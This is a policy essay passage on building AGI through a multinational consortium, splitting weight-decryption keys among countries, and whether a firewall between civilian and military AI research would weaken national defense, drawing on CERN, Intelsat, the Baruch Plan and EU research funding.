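Some people want several countries to build AGI together, partly so that no single army can control it. In 2023 the researchers Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Others have called for a "CERN for AI" or a body modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964, in which countries' votes depended on how much they invested in and used the system.

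A shared project could make the firewall harder to remove. Suppose five countries each held one part of the key that decrypts the model's weights, and decryption required any four parts. No government could take the model or change the rules alone, even under an emergency law, and any two could block the other three.

CERN is a poor model in one respect, because it must publish its results. Publishing the weights of an AGI would give them to every army in the world. Without publication, members would have to trust one another with a secret that could decide a war, which is more trust than CERN's convention requires. The convention lets a member state withhold information if it thinks sharing would harm its security. In an AGI project, a similar exception could cover nearly everything.

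The host country would also have an advantage, because its police and soldiers could enter the data center. Splitting the key would not help if the model were already running there. War can break up a partnership too. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the German laboratory that operates a large X-ray laser near Hamburg, notes that Russia contributed about 27% of the laser's construction costs. He writes that the war in Ukraine has called such financial ties into question.

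In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of atomic energy technology and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. A country that is ahead in AI might make a similar offer and be refused.

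A smaller first step would be a project to develop ways of verifying an agreement that limits AI, such as controls built into chips. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes placing it in one of the Energy Department's laboratories, separate from the main AGI project. Because its work would be less sensitive, its staff would need less strict clearances, and it could cooperate with similar projects abroad.

### Whether a firewall weakens defense

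The most serious objection to a firewall between civilian and military research is that a country might need the technology to survive. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments* calls the European project a peace project at its core, but argues that rethinking dual use is vital to Europe's ability to defend itself. If Russia or China immediately puts every civilian advance to military use, a democracy whose rules delay it from doing the same could lose a war.

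A firewall's effect on the armed forces depends on what it blocks. A CERN-style ban on all military work would hamper them greatly, and few governments would keep it in a crisis. If the armed forces instead received a finished copy of each model, they would mainly lose time and the power to shape the shared model. A two-month review before each transfer could still be too long for cyber defense, where attackers might already be using an equally good model.

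For defensive cyber work, the program could have standing permission to search government systems, hospitals and power grids for flaws and report them to the manufacturers. It would need approval to use the same flaws to break into foreign networks. The NSA's use of Mythos for both kinds of work shows how hard they could be to separate. The inspector would have to compare the number of flaws the program reported with the number it kept secret.

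Some defenses, such as those protecting nuclear forces and troops in the field, need secrecy and a close link to the military. The armed forces could build these from their own copy of the shared model. The objection is strongest if they need the shared model itself to be different, for instance because it handles incomplete information badly. A rule against military requirements for that model would then hinder these defenses. The civilian agency should therefore be able to accept a change that also helps civilians, provided it publishes the request.

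The EU may soon test a compromise between banning defense spending in its research program and leaving it unlimited. Under the member governments' plan, the EU's innovation agency could spend up to a fixed share of one part of the next program on defense technology. A cap is easier to check than a word like "peaceful", and raising it would take a visible decision. However, governments might still raise or drop the cap in a crisis, and it would not show whether projects in the civilian part had military uses.
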